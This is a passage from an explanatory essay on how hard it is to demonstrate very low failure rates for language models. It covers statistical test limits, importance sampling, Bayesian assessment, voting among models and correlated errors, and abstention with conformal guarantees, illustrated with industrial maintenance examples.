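Testing of this kind is impractical at the failure rates that aviation demands. Showing fewer than one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy of the software. With 10,000 copies running side by side, it would still take 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated that software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

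They also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years, because it would almost never cause a failure.

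Software that acts rarely is easier to test. If a program receives one input a month in service but testers can try ten a second, testing to the same target would take only 16 days by Butler and Finelli's formula. Language models can also answer many test questions in parallel. But someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which they point out often takes longer than running the program. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, grading 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, and grading 880,000 takes about 73,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work.

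Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a flawless record tells us about the future. Suppose that every failure probability seems equally plausible before the test. After n successes in a row, the chance that the next m tasks also succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

A model that has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure therefore has only an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without one. To raise that chance to 99 percent, it would need to complete about 297,000 tasks without a failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, but another states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

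### Testing where the failures are

Testers can save effort if they know which inputs are likely to make a model fail. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to find those inputs automatically. Five nines, or 99.999 percent reliability, means 10 failures per million tasks, compared with 1,000 at 99.9 percent. Showing that the failure rate is below 10 per million takes 300,000 tests without a failure. Measuring a rate of 10 per million with a standard error of 10 percent of that rate takes about 10 million random tests.

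The researchers turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with blanks. In one, the model has to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls, and the fraction of the golf balls that are blue. Software filled the blanks with different names, numbers and fractions to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem, and a formula supplied the correct answers. The researchers tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every question several times, and the researchers counted a failure if the majority vote was wrong or tied.

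The failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In the juggling problem, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 that could fill that blank. The model was thus about 140 times as likely to fail a question with 2/7 as one with another fraction. In one answer, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86 percent of Qwen's failures came when the water term of the ratio was 1, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

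The researchers exploited this bunching with a technique called the cross-entropy method:

1. The software starts by giving every possible value of every blank an equal chance.
2. It draws a batch of questions, runs the model on them and keeps those that failed.
3. For each blank, it calculates how often each value occurs among the failures, with a correction for values that it was already choosing more often than at random.
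4. It moves its chances a tenth of the way towards those frequencies and draws a new batch. It does this ten times.
5. It mixes in 10 to 50 percent of purely random questions, so that it never ignores any input entirely.
6. It estimates the failure probability from the questions drawn this way, using

estimate = (1 / N) × the sum of P / Q over all failed questions,

where N is the number of questions, P is a question's chance in purely random sampling and Q is its chance in the new sampling. Suppose that the software puts 2/7 in half of 10,000 questions instead of in one out of 31. Each failure on a 2/7 question then counts as (1/31) / (1/2), or about 0.065 of a failure, and any other failure counts as about 1.94. If 40 questions with 2/7 fail and one other question fails, the estimate is (40 × 0.065 + 1.94) / 10,000, or about 0.045 percent. Random sampling would have produced only four or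 five failures from which to estimate the same rate.

The largest saving in questions was 156-fold, for Gemini on a problem about harvesting fruit, with 16 votes per question. With four votes, the same problem gave almost no saving, and most savings in the study were less than fivefold. More votes remove scattered errors but not those that the model makes nearly every time, which also limits what voting can achieve. Each question with 16 votes still takes 16 runs of the model.

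The method can separate models that look equally good. Qwen and gpt-oss-20b both exceeded 99.9 percent accuracy on one problem, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often. The method requires a way to calculate the right answer and an input that testers can write as a template with blanks. A firm could probably build such a test for alarm settings by varying the tags, units and limits in the requirements, but it would struggle to do so for a technician's description of a strange noise. The software also can't adjust its sampling toward failures until it has found some, so it would not help find one fatal combination in a billion.

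### Combining tests with prior beliefs

An assessor usually knows something about a model before testing it, perhaps from its record on similar work. HIP-LLM, the method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose, combines such knowledge with test results and allows for its vagueness. Suppose the assessor expects the model to succeed on 80 to 90 percent of tasks and trusts that expectation as much as 30 to 100 test results. If μ is the expected success rate and ν is the number of results it is worth, then after C successes in N tests the estimated success rate is

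(C + μν) / (N + ν).

With 290 successes in 300 tests, the estimated probability of success is 92.5 percent under the most pessimistic beliefs (μ = 0.8, ν = 100) and 96.1 percent under the most optimistic (μ = 0.9, ν = 30). With 2,900 successes in 3,000 tests, the range narrows to between 96.1 and 96.6 percent. Beliefs matter more when failures are rare. After 3,000 flawless tests, the estimated probability of failure would still range from 0.1 to 0.65 percent under the same beliefs.

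This is a simplified version for one kind of task. The full method also treats μ and ν as uncertain and shares them across related kinds of task, so good results on Python questions raise the estimate for C++ questions but not for legal ones. The software then weights each kind of task by its share of the operational profile and calculates the highest and lowest estimates that the assessor's beliefs allow. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6 percent and 1,900 tests, the median estimates ranged from 57.4 to 58.2 percent, just below the true rate. The 90 percent interval, from 54.5 to 61.0 percent, included it, so a firm should look at that wider interval.

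### When test results stop applying

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the test record, not just a similar one. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The operating record would normally not contain that combination. A new customer whose equipment occasionally sends it will see failures that the record gave no reason to expect.

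Even a change in the mix of ordinary questions can alter a model's success rate. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91 percent of BoolQ's yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55 percent of RACE-H's multiple-choice ones. Its success rate would be 87 percent with nine BoolQ questions for every RACE-H question, and 59 percent with the proportions reversed. The same reversal would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate only from 89 to 85 percent.

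Grading errors can make a model look more or less reliable than it is. If graders miss half of all failures, the firm needs twice as many tests with no recorded failures to support the same claim. Errors in the answer key can make the model look less reliable, and more testing with the same key will not correct them.

Faulty tasks are one reason METR doesn't report a 99 percent time horizon. Another is that it's difficult to design enough very short tasks and get reliable human times for them. By the 3/p rule, even a flawless model would need to pass 300 independent tasks to show a success rate above 99 percent. METR does about 1,000 runs per model, but it runs each task six times, so these cover only about 170 tasks. If a model always passes or always fails a task, the five extra runs add no information about how it would do on other tasks.

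Tests can also depend on one another because an agent remembers earlier sessions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) offers a method for assessing reliability when independence is doubtful. The assessor states the doubt explicitly, and the calculation accounts for it in a conservative limit on the failure probability.

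### The cost of an update

When a vendor updates a model, the firm is no longer using the software it tested, so strictly speaking its count of flawless tests returns to zero. If the vendor releases four updates a year, and experts spend five minutes grading each of 3,000 answers every time, the grading takes 1,000 hours a year. For a limit of one failure in 10,000, the grading would take five or six people working full time. Automatic grading removes most of this work where a program can check the answers, but it doesn't remove all the delay. METR's 1,000 runs should take about a day, yet an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the test software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious successes. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can postpone updates, but it then has to wait for the improvements they bring.

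The old model's record may still help in assessing its replacement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists the past operation of similar software among the evidence an assessor can use. But Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that reusing the old estimate unchanged can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better.

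To see why, suppose a firm thinks its old model is equally likely to have a failure rate of zero or one in 100, and knows that an update made any failures ten times rarer. The new model then completes 500 tasks without a failure. That result would almost rule out a failure rate of one in 100, but not one in 1,000. If the firm used the old model's possible failure rates, it would calculate an expected failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 for the new model, when the correct figure is about 38 in 100,000.

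Ordinary use can supply new evidence, but slowly. Bosch's maintenance chatbot gave 10,664 answers in a little over eight months. At that pace, a new version would take just over two months to give 3,000 answers and about 55 years to give 880,000. A hundred similar production lines using the same version could give 880,000 in about seven months, if their questions were similar and someone detected every failure. Bosch's record would not be enough, because nobody checked the answers that users had not flagged.

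Experts could instead check a random sample of the answers the model gives in service, which would reflect the real mix of questions. If an update raised the failure probability from 0.1 to 1 percent, a sample of 300 answers would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one failure. But if the experts checked one answer in ten, the model would have given about 30 wrong answers by the time they had checked 300.

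## Can voting among models remove the errors?

Testing only measures a model's failure rate. A firm that wants a lower one can run each task several times and take the answer that most of the runs give. Suppose that each run is wrong with probability p and that the runs fail independently. With an odd number of runs, n, the chance that most of them are wrong is

P(majority wrong) = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k above n/2,

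where k is the number of wrong runs and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For five runs with an error rate of 5 percent, this is

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0012,

or a wrong majority on about 0.12 percent of tasks. The rate falls quickly as the number of runs grows:

| Runs per task | Wrong majorities per million tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 7,250 |
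| 5 | 1,158 |
| 9 | 33 |
| 13 | 1.0 |

Thirteen runs of a model that fails on one task in twenty would therefore beat the Six Sigma target of 3.4 defects per million. The actual failure rate could be even lower, because the formula counts a failure whenever most runs are wrong. If the wrong runs all give different answers, the right answer can still get the most votes.

Voting works only if the runs fail independently. Five votes would cut the erratic ticket sorter's failure rate from 10 percent to 0.9 percent. The patchy sorter would still fail on 10 percent of tickets, because all five runs would make the same mistake. Voting can also increase errors. If a model gets a question wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of five runs will get it wrong 68 percent of the time. Real models have both erratic and consistent failures, and voting among GPT-5's runs would not help with the tasks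 that METR found it always failed.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive success for voting so far is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99 percent of moves right would make its first mistake after about 100 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made all the moves correctly.

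MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out all earlier moves, so it doesn't grow as the puzzle goes on. The researchers found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks.

For each move, MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a run is right with probability p, and all the wrong runs agree on a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

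1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k),

and the chance of a perfect game is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. At 99 percent per move, (1 − p)/p is about 0.0101. A lead of three votes leaves about one wrong decision per million moves, which gives a 34 percent chance of a perfect game. A lead of four leaves about one per hundred million, and the chance rises to 99 percent. Each extra vote of lead makes wrong decisions 99 times rarer but adds only about one call per move, so by this formula a lead of six would be enough for a billion moves.

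This efficiency depends on the small steps. If each call had to make 1,000 moves, MAKER would need about 23,000 calls on average to collect one vote with every move correct.

MAKER also rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, and then requests a new one. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. With these rules and a lead of three votes, GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, completed the puzzle without an error. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of an error-free run.

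Meyerson and colleagues tested whether the model's errors were independent by running it twice on 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. But each run had only about ten errors, so this test would have missed a moderate correlation. In the full game, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most if errors were independent. This happened considerably more often, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them.

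One move needed 18 votes. Some runs had misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Luckily, they wrote the resulting position in two different ways. MAKER requires votes to match exactly, so it split the wrong votes between two answers.

Few industrial tasks suit voting as well as this puzzle. The researchers put the strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to apply two short rules. They knew the steps in advance, each step had one right answer, and the software could compare answers character by character. Copying alarm settings from a plant's requirements into a control program comes close to this. Voting is less suited to working out why a pump is noisy, because nobody can list the steps beforehand and two correct explanations may share hardly any words. In a preliminary experiment, the system divided up multiplication problems by itself. With enough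 votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers, but multiplication also has exact answers.

### A report of 3.4 defects per million

A system for ordinary office work appears to have reached the Six Sigma target. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira et al., 2026) describes a product of the researchers' employer, Lyzr, which sells software for building AI agents. The system splits a job, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small actions and gives each action to five runs spread over small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Separate software then groups answers with similar meanings, and the largest group wins. If the vote is contested, the system adds more runs, up to 13. The researchers report that voting reduced the error rate per action from 5 percent to 3.4 defects per million opportunities (DPMO), a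 14,700-fold improvement.

Their own analysis of correlated errors contradicts this. Error correlation is the degree to which two models, or two runs of one model, fail on the same inputs. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Patel and colleagues give the formula

P(system wrong) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(majority wrong) + ρ × p,

where ρ is the correlation and P(majority wrong) is the figure for independent runs. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different companies. With 13 runs and an error rate of 5 percent, the result is

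0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004,

or about 4,000 DPMO. That is still 12 times better than a single run, but nearly 1,200 times worse than the figure they report. Almost all of it comes from the second term, which doesn't depend on the number of runs. To get down to 3.4 DPMO, the correlation would have to be about 0.00005.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that their system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. They seem to have solved for the wrong quantity, since their expression gives 1 − ρ, the share of cases in which the runs must fail independently, rather than the correlation ρ.

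The figure of 3.4 also looks calculated, not measured. An appendix states that the DPMO figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", and the paper gives no count of the actions tested. At 3.4 DPMO, finding three or four failures would have required checking about a million actions. The figures also don't match the formula, which gives 1.0 DPMO for 13 runs instead of 3.4, and 33 for nine runs instead of the 80 in the results table.

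The extra runs also can't help if the first five settle on a wrong answer. The paper gives a three-to-two split as its example of a contested vote. If the system accepts every majority of four or five, it could accept a wrong answer about 30 times per million, even if the errors are fully independent.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share. How well voting works therefore depends on how often different models make the same errors.

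### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a firm that chooses the most accurate models will tend to get ones that make the same errors.

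When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting can't show which one.

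This comparison understates the benefit of voting a little, because the panel included models that scored below 60 percent. The average model scored about 75 percent, so the vote removed more than a third of the average model's errors. But if 15 models with that average score had made errors independently, the majority would have been correct about 98 percent of the time. Some of the hardest questions depended on documents that the researchers had not supplied, or on court rulings issued after the models' training. Fifteen maintenance assistants would have the same problem if none of them had the relevant pump manual.

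A panel's real size can be expressed as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is now the average correlation over all pairs. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when judging whether one sentence followed from another, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0 percent, practically the same as its best member at 71.8 percent, although independent judges would have scored about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

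Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. A panel with few effective votes can also still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single combination. Changing the prompt added much less than changing the model family.

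### Why correlation matters more as models improve

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the smallest possible panel, two models that each judge whether a claim is true. They define false agreement as both models accepting a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p_1 and p_2, the rate of false agreement is

p_1 × p_2 + ρ × √(p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2)).

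The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

The researchers tested 15 models from five families, mostly by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. One reason is that the models were wrong about a fifth of the time, so two models would both be wrong on about 4 percent of claims (0.2 × 0.2) even if their errors were uncorrelated.

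Correlation matters most at the low failure rates that industry wants. If each model is wrong on 1 percent of claims and the correlation is 0.36, the first term is 0.01 percent and the second is 0.36 percent. The two models are then wrong together on 0.37 percent of claims, less than a threefold improvement on one model alone. When errors are rare, false agreement is close to ρ × p, the same term that dominates the calculation for the Six Sigma Agent.

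Correlation between pairs still isn't enough to predict how a larger panel will do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that panels with the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations can have different rates of failing all together. A small example shows how. Three models, A, B and C, face four equally common types of question:

| Type of question | Wrong models, first panel | Wrong models, second panel |
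|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |
| Majority vote is right | 75% | 25% |
| At least one model is right | 75% | 100% |

In both panels, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as would happen if the errors were independent. But voting gives the right answer three times as often in the first panel as in the second.

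Chen uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing the best model for each question, is wrong on all of those questions, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. In one test, 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, and the study of Colombian law found a faulty question among its ten hardest.

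On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 percent, and choosing perfectly among them for each question would have raised the score to 96.7 percent. Chen tried four programs that chose a model based on the question, but none did meaningfully better than always using the best model.

### Choosing models that differ

A firm could look for models that share fewer errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, add models to a panel one at a time, choosing the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions, their best panel of five had an error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate models.

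They also calculate how far voting could go with an unlimited number of models. In their analysis, each model's success depends partly on how hard a question is for all models and partly on chance. Voting averages out the chance but not the shared difficulty, which leaves an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √r),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value from the standard bell curve falls below x, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and r is the correlation in underlying difficulty. The average r on the medical questions was 0.55. If each model were wrong 5 percent of the time, even an infinite panel with that correlation would be wrong 1.3 percent of the time.

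The same formula gives a second estimate for the Six Sigma Agent. The correlation of 0.08 between its errors corresponds to an r of about 0.26, which leaves about 600 DPMO however many models vote. This is lower than the first estimate of 4,000 because it assumes a different pattern of shared failures, but it is still almost 180 times the Six Sigma target. The estimate may also be too low, because Chen found that all the models failed together about 2.5 times as often as this kind of formula predicts.

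In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose a panel without marked test questions. They collect answers from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and measure how well pairs of answers compress together, since texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed as one file. They then pick sets of five models whose answers have little structure in common. On ten benchmarks, majority votes of these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. Removing one wrong answer in ten is worthwhile if the firm is already paying for five models, but reaching the Six Sigma target would take a further reduction of more than 30,000-fold.

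### The same problem in older systems

Engineers hoped for the same benefit from voting long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a vote of the programs' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. The versions were good, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than expected if the versions failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

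Different programmers made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because they had copied one another. As with the models tested on Colombian law, anyone who could have identified the best version in advance would not have needed a vote.

IEC 61508, the safety standard, allows for shared failures when a system has two or more channels, such as two sensors that can each trigger a shutdown. Engineers estimate a beta factor, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that would disable the other channels too. (It is not the same quantity as Chen's β.) A flood, a wrong calibration or a bad batch of parts could cause such a common-cause failure. If each of two channels fails on 1 percent of demands and the beta factor is 5 percent, the chance that both fail is about

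0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)^2 ≈ 0.0006.

The second channel makes a dangerous failure about 17 times rarer, whereas it would be 100 times rarer if the channels failed independently. The standard's guidance gives beta factors of up to about 10 percent for sensors and valves, and lower ones for logic units. Engineers achieve a low factor by keeping the channels physically apart and making them work in different ways, such as by pairing a pressure switch with a temperature sensor.

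When failures are rare, the beta factor plays the same role in this calculation as ρ in the formula for false agreement. Two language models would therefore need an error correlation of about 0.05 to match this pair of sensors. Patel and colleagues report 0.08 for models from different companies, and the least correlated pair on Kohli's panel had 0.16. Those correlations may not hold for models that fail on only 1 percent of tasks. A firm also could not simply use them as beta factors in a safety case, because the standard's method covers random hardware failures, and a language model's errors are systematic.

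## Can a model decline the cases it would get wrong?

When a panel of models disagrees, the software can abstain and pass the case to a person instead of using the winning answer. It can do the same with a single model if it has some measure of confidence in each answer. C. K. Chow had already worked out how to weigh the harm of errors against the burden of rejecting cases in 1970, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026).

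The modern name for this is selective prediction. The software computes a confidence score for each answer, gives the answer if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise declines. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the result with two numbers:

coverage = answers given / all cases

risk = wrong answers given / answers given.

Suppose a maintenance assistant receives 1,000 questions and would get 120 of them wrong if it answered them all. Raising the threshold might have these effects:

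| Lowest confidence accepted | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 950 | 86 | 9.1% | 16 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 56 | 6.6% | 86 |
| 0.90 | 650 | 26 | 4.0% | 256 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 488 |

At the highest threshold, the error rate falls to 2 percent, which is a sixth of what it was but still about 5,900 times the Six Sigma target. The assistant withholds 488 right answers to stop 112 wrong ones. A stricter threshold may not help. If the eight remaining errors all come from an abbreviation that the model misreads with full confidence, they score as high as the best right answers. Raising the threshold would then remove only right answers and increase the error rate.

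Even a perfect confidence score would have to decline some cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest possible share as

(μ − α) / (1 − α),

where μ is the error rate without abstention and α is the target. Getting from 12 to 2 percent means declining at least 10.2 percent of cases, or about 102 questions, all of which the model would have got wrong. The assistant in the table declined 600. The other 498 are the price of a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

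### Why calibration is not enough

A threshold needs discrimination, and calibration can't replace it. The erratic ticket sorter is perfectly calibrated, but because it has 90 percent confidence in every ticket, any threshold will accept either all its answers or none. Recalibrating the scores would tell the firm more exactly how many errors to expect, but it wouldn't help find them, because, as *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out, a recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order leaves discrimination unchanged.

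Counting only the errors can hide this problem. If the maintenance assistant declined 600 of 1,000 questions at random, it would give about 48 wrong answers instead of 120. A vendor could advertise that as a 60 percent cut in hallucinations, although 12 percent of the answers given would still be wrong.

The invented assistant's discrimination is about 0.82, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published results for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, well above the 0.54 that Rabanser and colleagues measured for their most accurate agent. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25 percent and measured the share of right answers it had to withhold to reduce that rate to 5 percent. The share was 52 percent at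 a discrimination of 0.71 and about 28 percent at 0.85, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or more. The exact shares depend on how the simulation spread the scores, but none of the methods they reviewed for factual questions came close to 0.95.

Yona and colleagues suggest that a model should often express its doubt instead of refusing to answer. This suits advice better than control. A technician can use an answer like "probably the filter, but check the pump", but a controller waiting for a set-point can't act on a hedged answer.

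### Where the confidence score comes from

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. In Kotte's tests of six open-weight models on eight datasets, a score of this kind separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance on most tasks, but it reached 0.82 for copying named fields from a text into a structured record. That task resembles copying alarm settings, and this result may be the most encouraging one for industry.

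In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which looks at meaning instead of wording. The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

entropy = −(q_1 ln q_1 + q_2 ln q_2 + …),

where q_1 is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. If ten answers all blame a blocked filter, the entropy is 0. If five blame the filter and five the pump, it is 0.69, and the software might decline. When Farquhar and colleagues used the method to detect hallucinations in 2024, discrimination averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. But ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0, so the method misses the same repeated errors that defeat voting.

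Later work has tried simpler signals. Self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree, was the best general score in Kotte's tests, with discrimination from 0.60 to 0.82. Kotte's version of semantic entropy did much worse, but the comparison was unfair because it grouped answers only when their text matched exactly.

Another approach is to have the model check its own answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tried this with a small Qwen model on school science questions. When the model answered only the 80 percent of questions with the highest self-check scores, it got 27.1 percent of them wrong, compared with 36.9 percent when the score was the average token probability. The share of questions it could answer with a 10 percent error rate rose from 0.9 to 46.3 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the self-check did worse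 than another score based on token probabilities. A firm therefore has to compare several scores on its own questions instead of choosing one from someone else's benchmark.

### Guarantees from past cases

A threshold that worked last month might have done so by luck. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from before the time of language models, uses past cases to give a guarantee about new ones. A firm that wanted a list of likely causes for each fault would proceed as follows:

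1. It collects a calibration set of past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. Suppose it has 99 faults with confirmed causes.
2. It computes a score for how badly the model did on each fault, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause.
3. It sorts the scores and takes a high quantile. For a 90 percent guarantee with n cases, this is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here it is the 90th smallest of the 99. Suppose it is 0.85.
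4. For each new fault, the software lists every cause that would score 0.85 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.15.

The list has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true cause. The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new fault's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 100 scores, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof doesn't require a good model, but a poor one produces longer lists.

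A guarantee about a list isn't a guarantee about single answers, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. For those, researchers use conformal risk control and related methods, which limit an error rate or some other loss. The original version limits the average loss. Kotte's version sets a threshold for abstention and limits the error rate among the answers given. It starts with a high threshold and takes the calibration cases that pass. To their error rate it adds a safety margin of

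√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of cases that passed and δ is the chance of a false guarantee that the firm will accept. If the total is within the target, the software lowers the threshold and tries again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the 1,000 maintenance questions are the calibration set, and the target and δ are both 10 percent. At a threshold of 0.95, the observed error rate plus the margin is 2.0 + 6.1 = 8.1 percent. At 0.90 the total is 4.0 + 4.8 = 8.8 percent, and at 0.80 it is 6.6 + 4.2 = 10.8 percent, which exceeds the target. The assistant therefore uses 0.90 and answers 65 percent of questions. Although only 4 percent of those answers were wrong in the calibration set, the firm can promise no better than 10 percent. A tighter formula would shrink the margin, but the firm would still need data.

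Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. With targets of 20 percent or stricter, the best formula could certify only 80 of them, mainly because the models' error rates were far above the targets. Copying fields had an error rate of about 3 percent and needed no abstention. On one set of trivia questions, the average error rate was 80 percent and the method could not guarantee any threshold. The guarantees it did give were trustworthy, since over five random splits of the data, the error rate on the test cases exceeded the target for only 1 of 409 certified thresholds.

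### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to an average over future cases, so error rates can differ widely between groups of cases. If 5 percent of 900 day-shift answers and 55 percent of 100 night-shift answers are wrong, the overall error rate is 10 percent and the assistant has met its target. The guarantee for lists also averages over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn. With 99 past faults, the true success rate for any one set will typically be within about three percentage points of 90 percent.

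Drift breaks the guarantee because new cases are no longer exchangeable with old ones. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded its 10 percent target in 14 of 16 tests. Under gradual change, a method that keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in cut the share of missed targets from 60 to 4 percent, but it still missed the target in 14 of the 16 tests with a new dataset. A stricter monitor missed none of the 16 targets, but it needs the correct answer for every case, including those it declined. A plant can't supply that answer if it replaces a pump without recording what was wrong with it.

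An output can meet the guarantee and still be too vague to be useful. A list of every possible cause, for example, always contains the true one. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto that makes doubtful claims less specific until the guarantee holds. "Tighten the bolt to 45 newton-metres" might become "tighten the bolt to the specified torque" and then "tighten the bolt". The last version is almost certainly true, but it doesn't tell the technician what torque to use.

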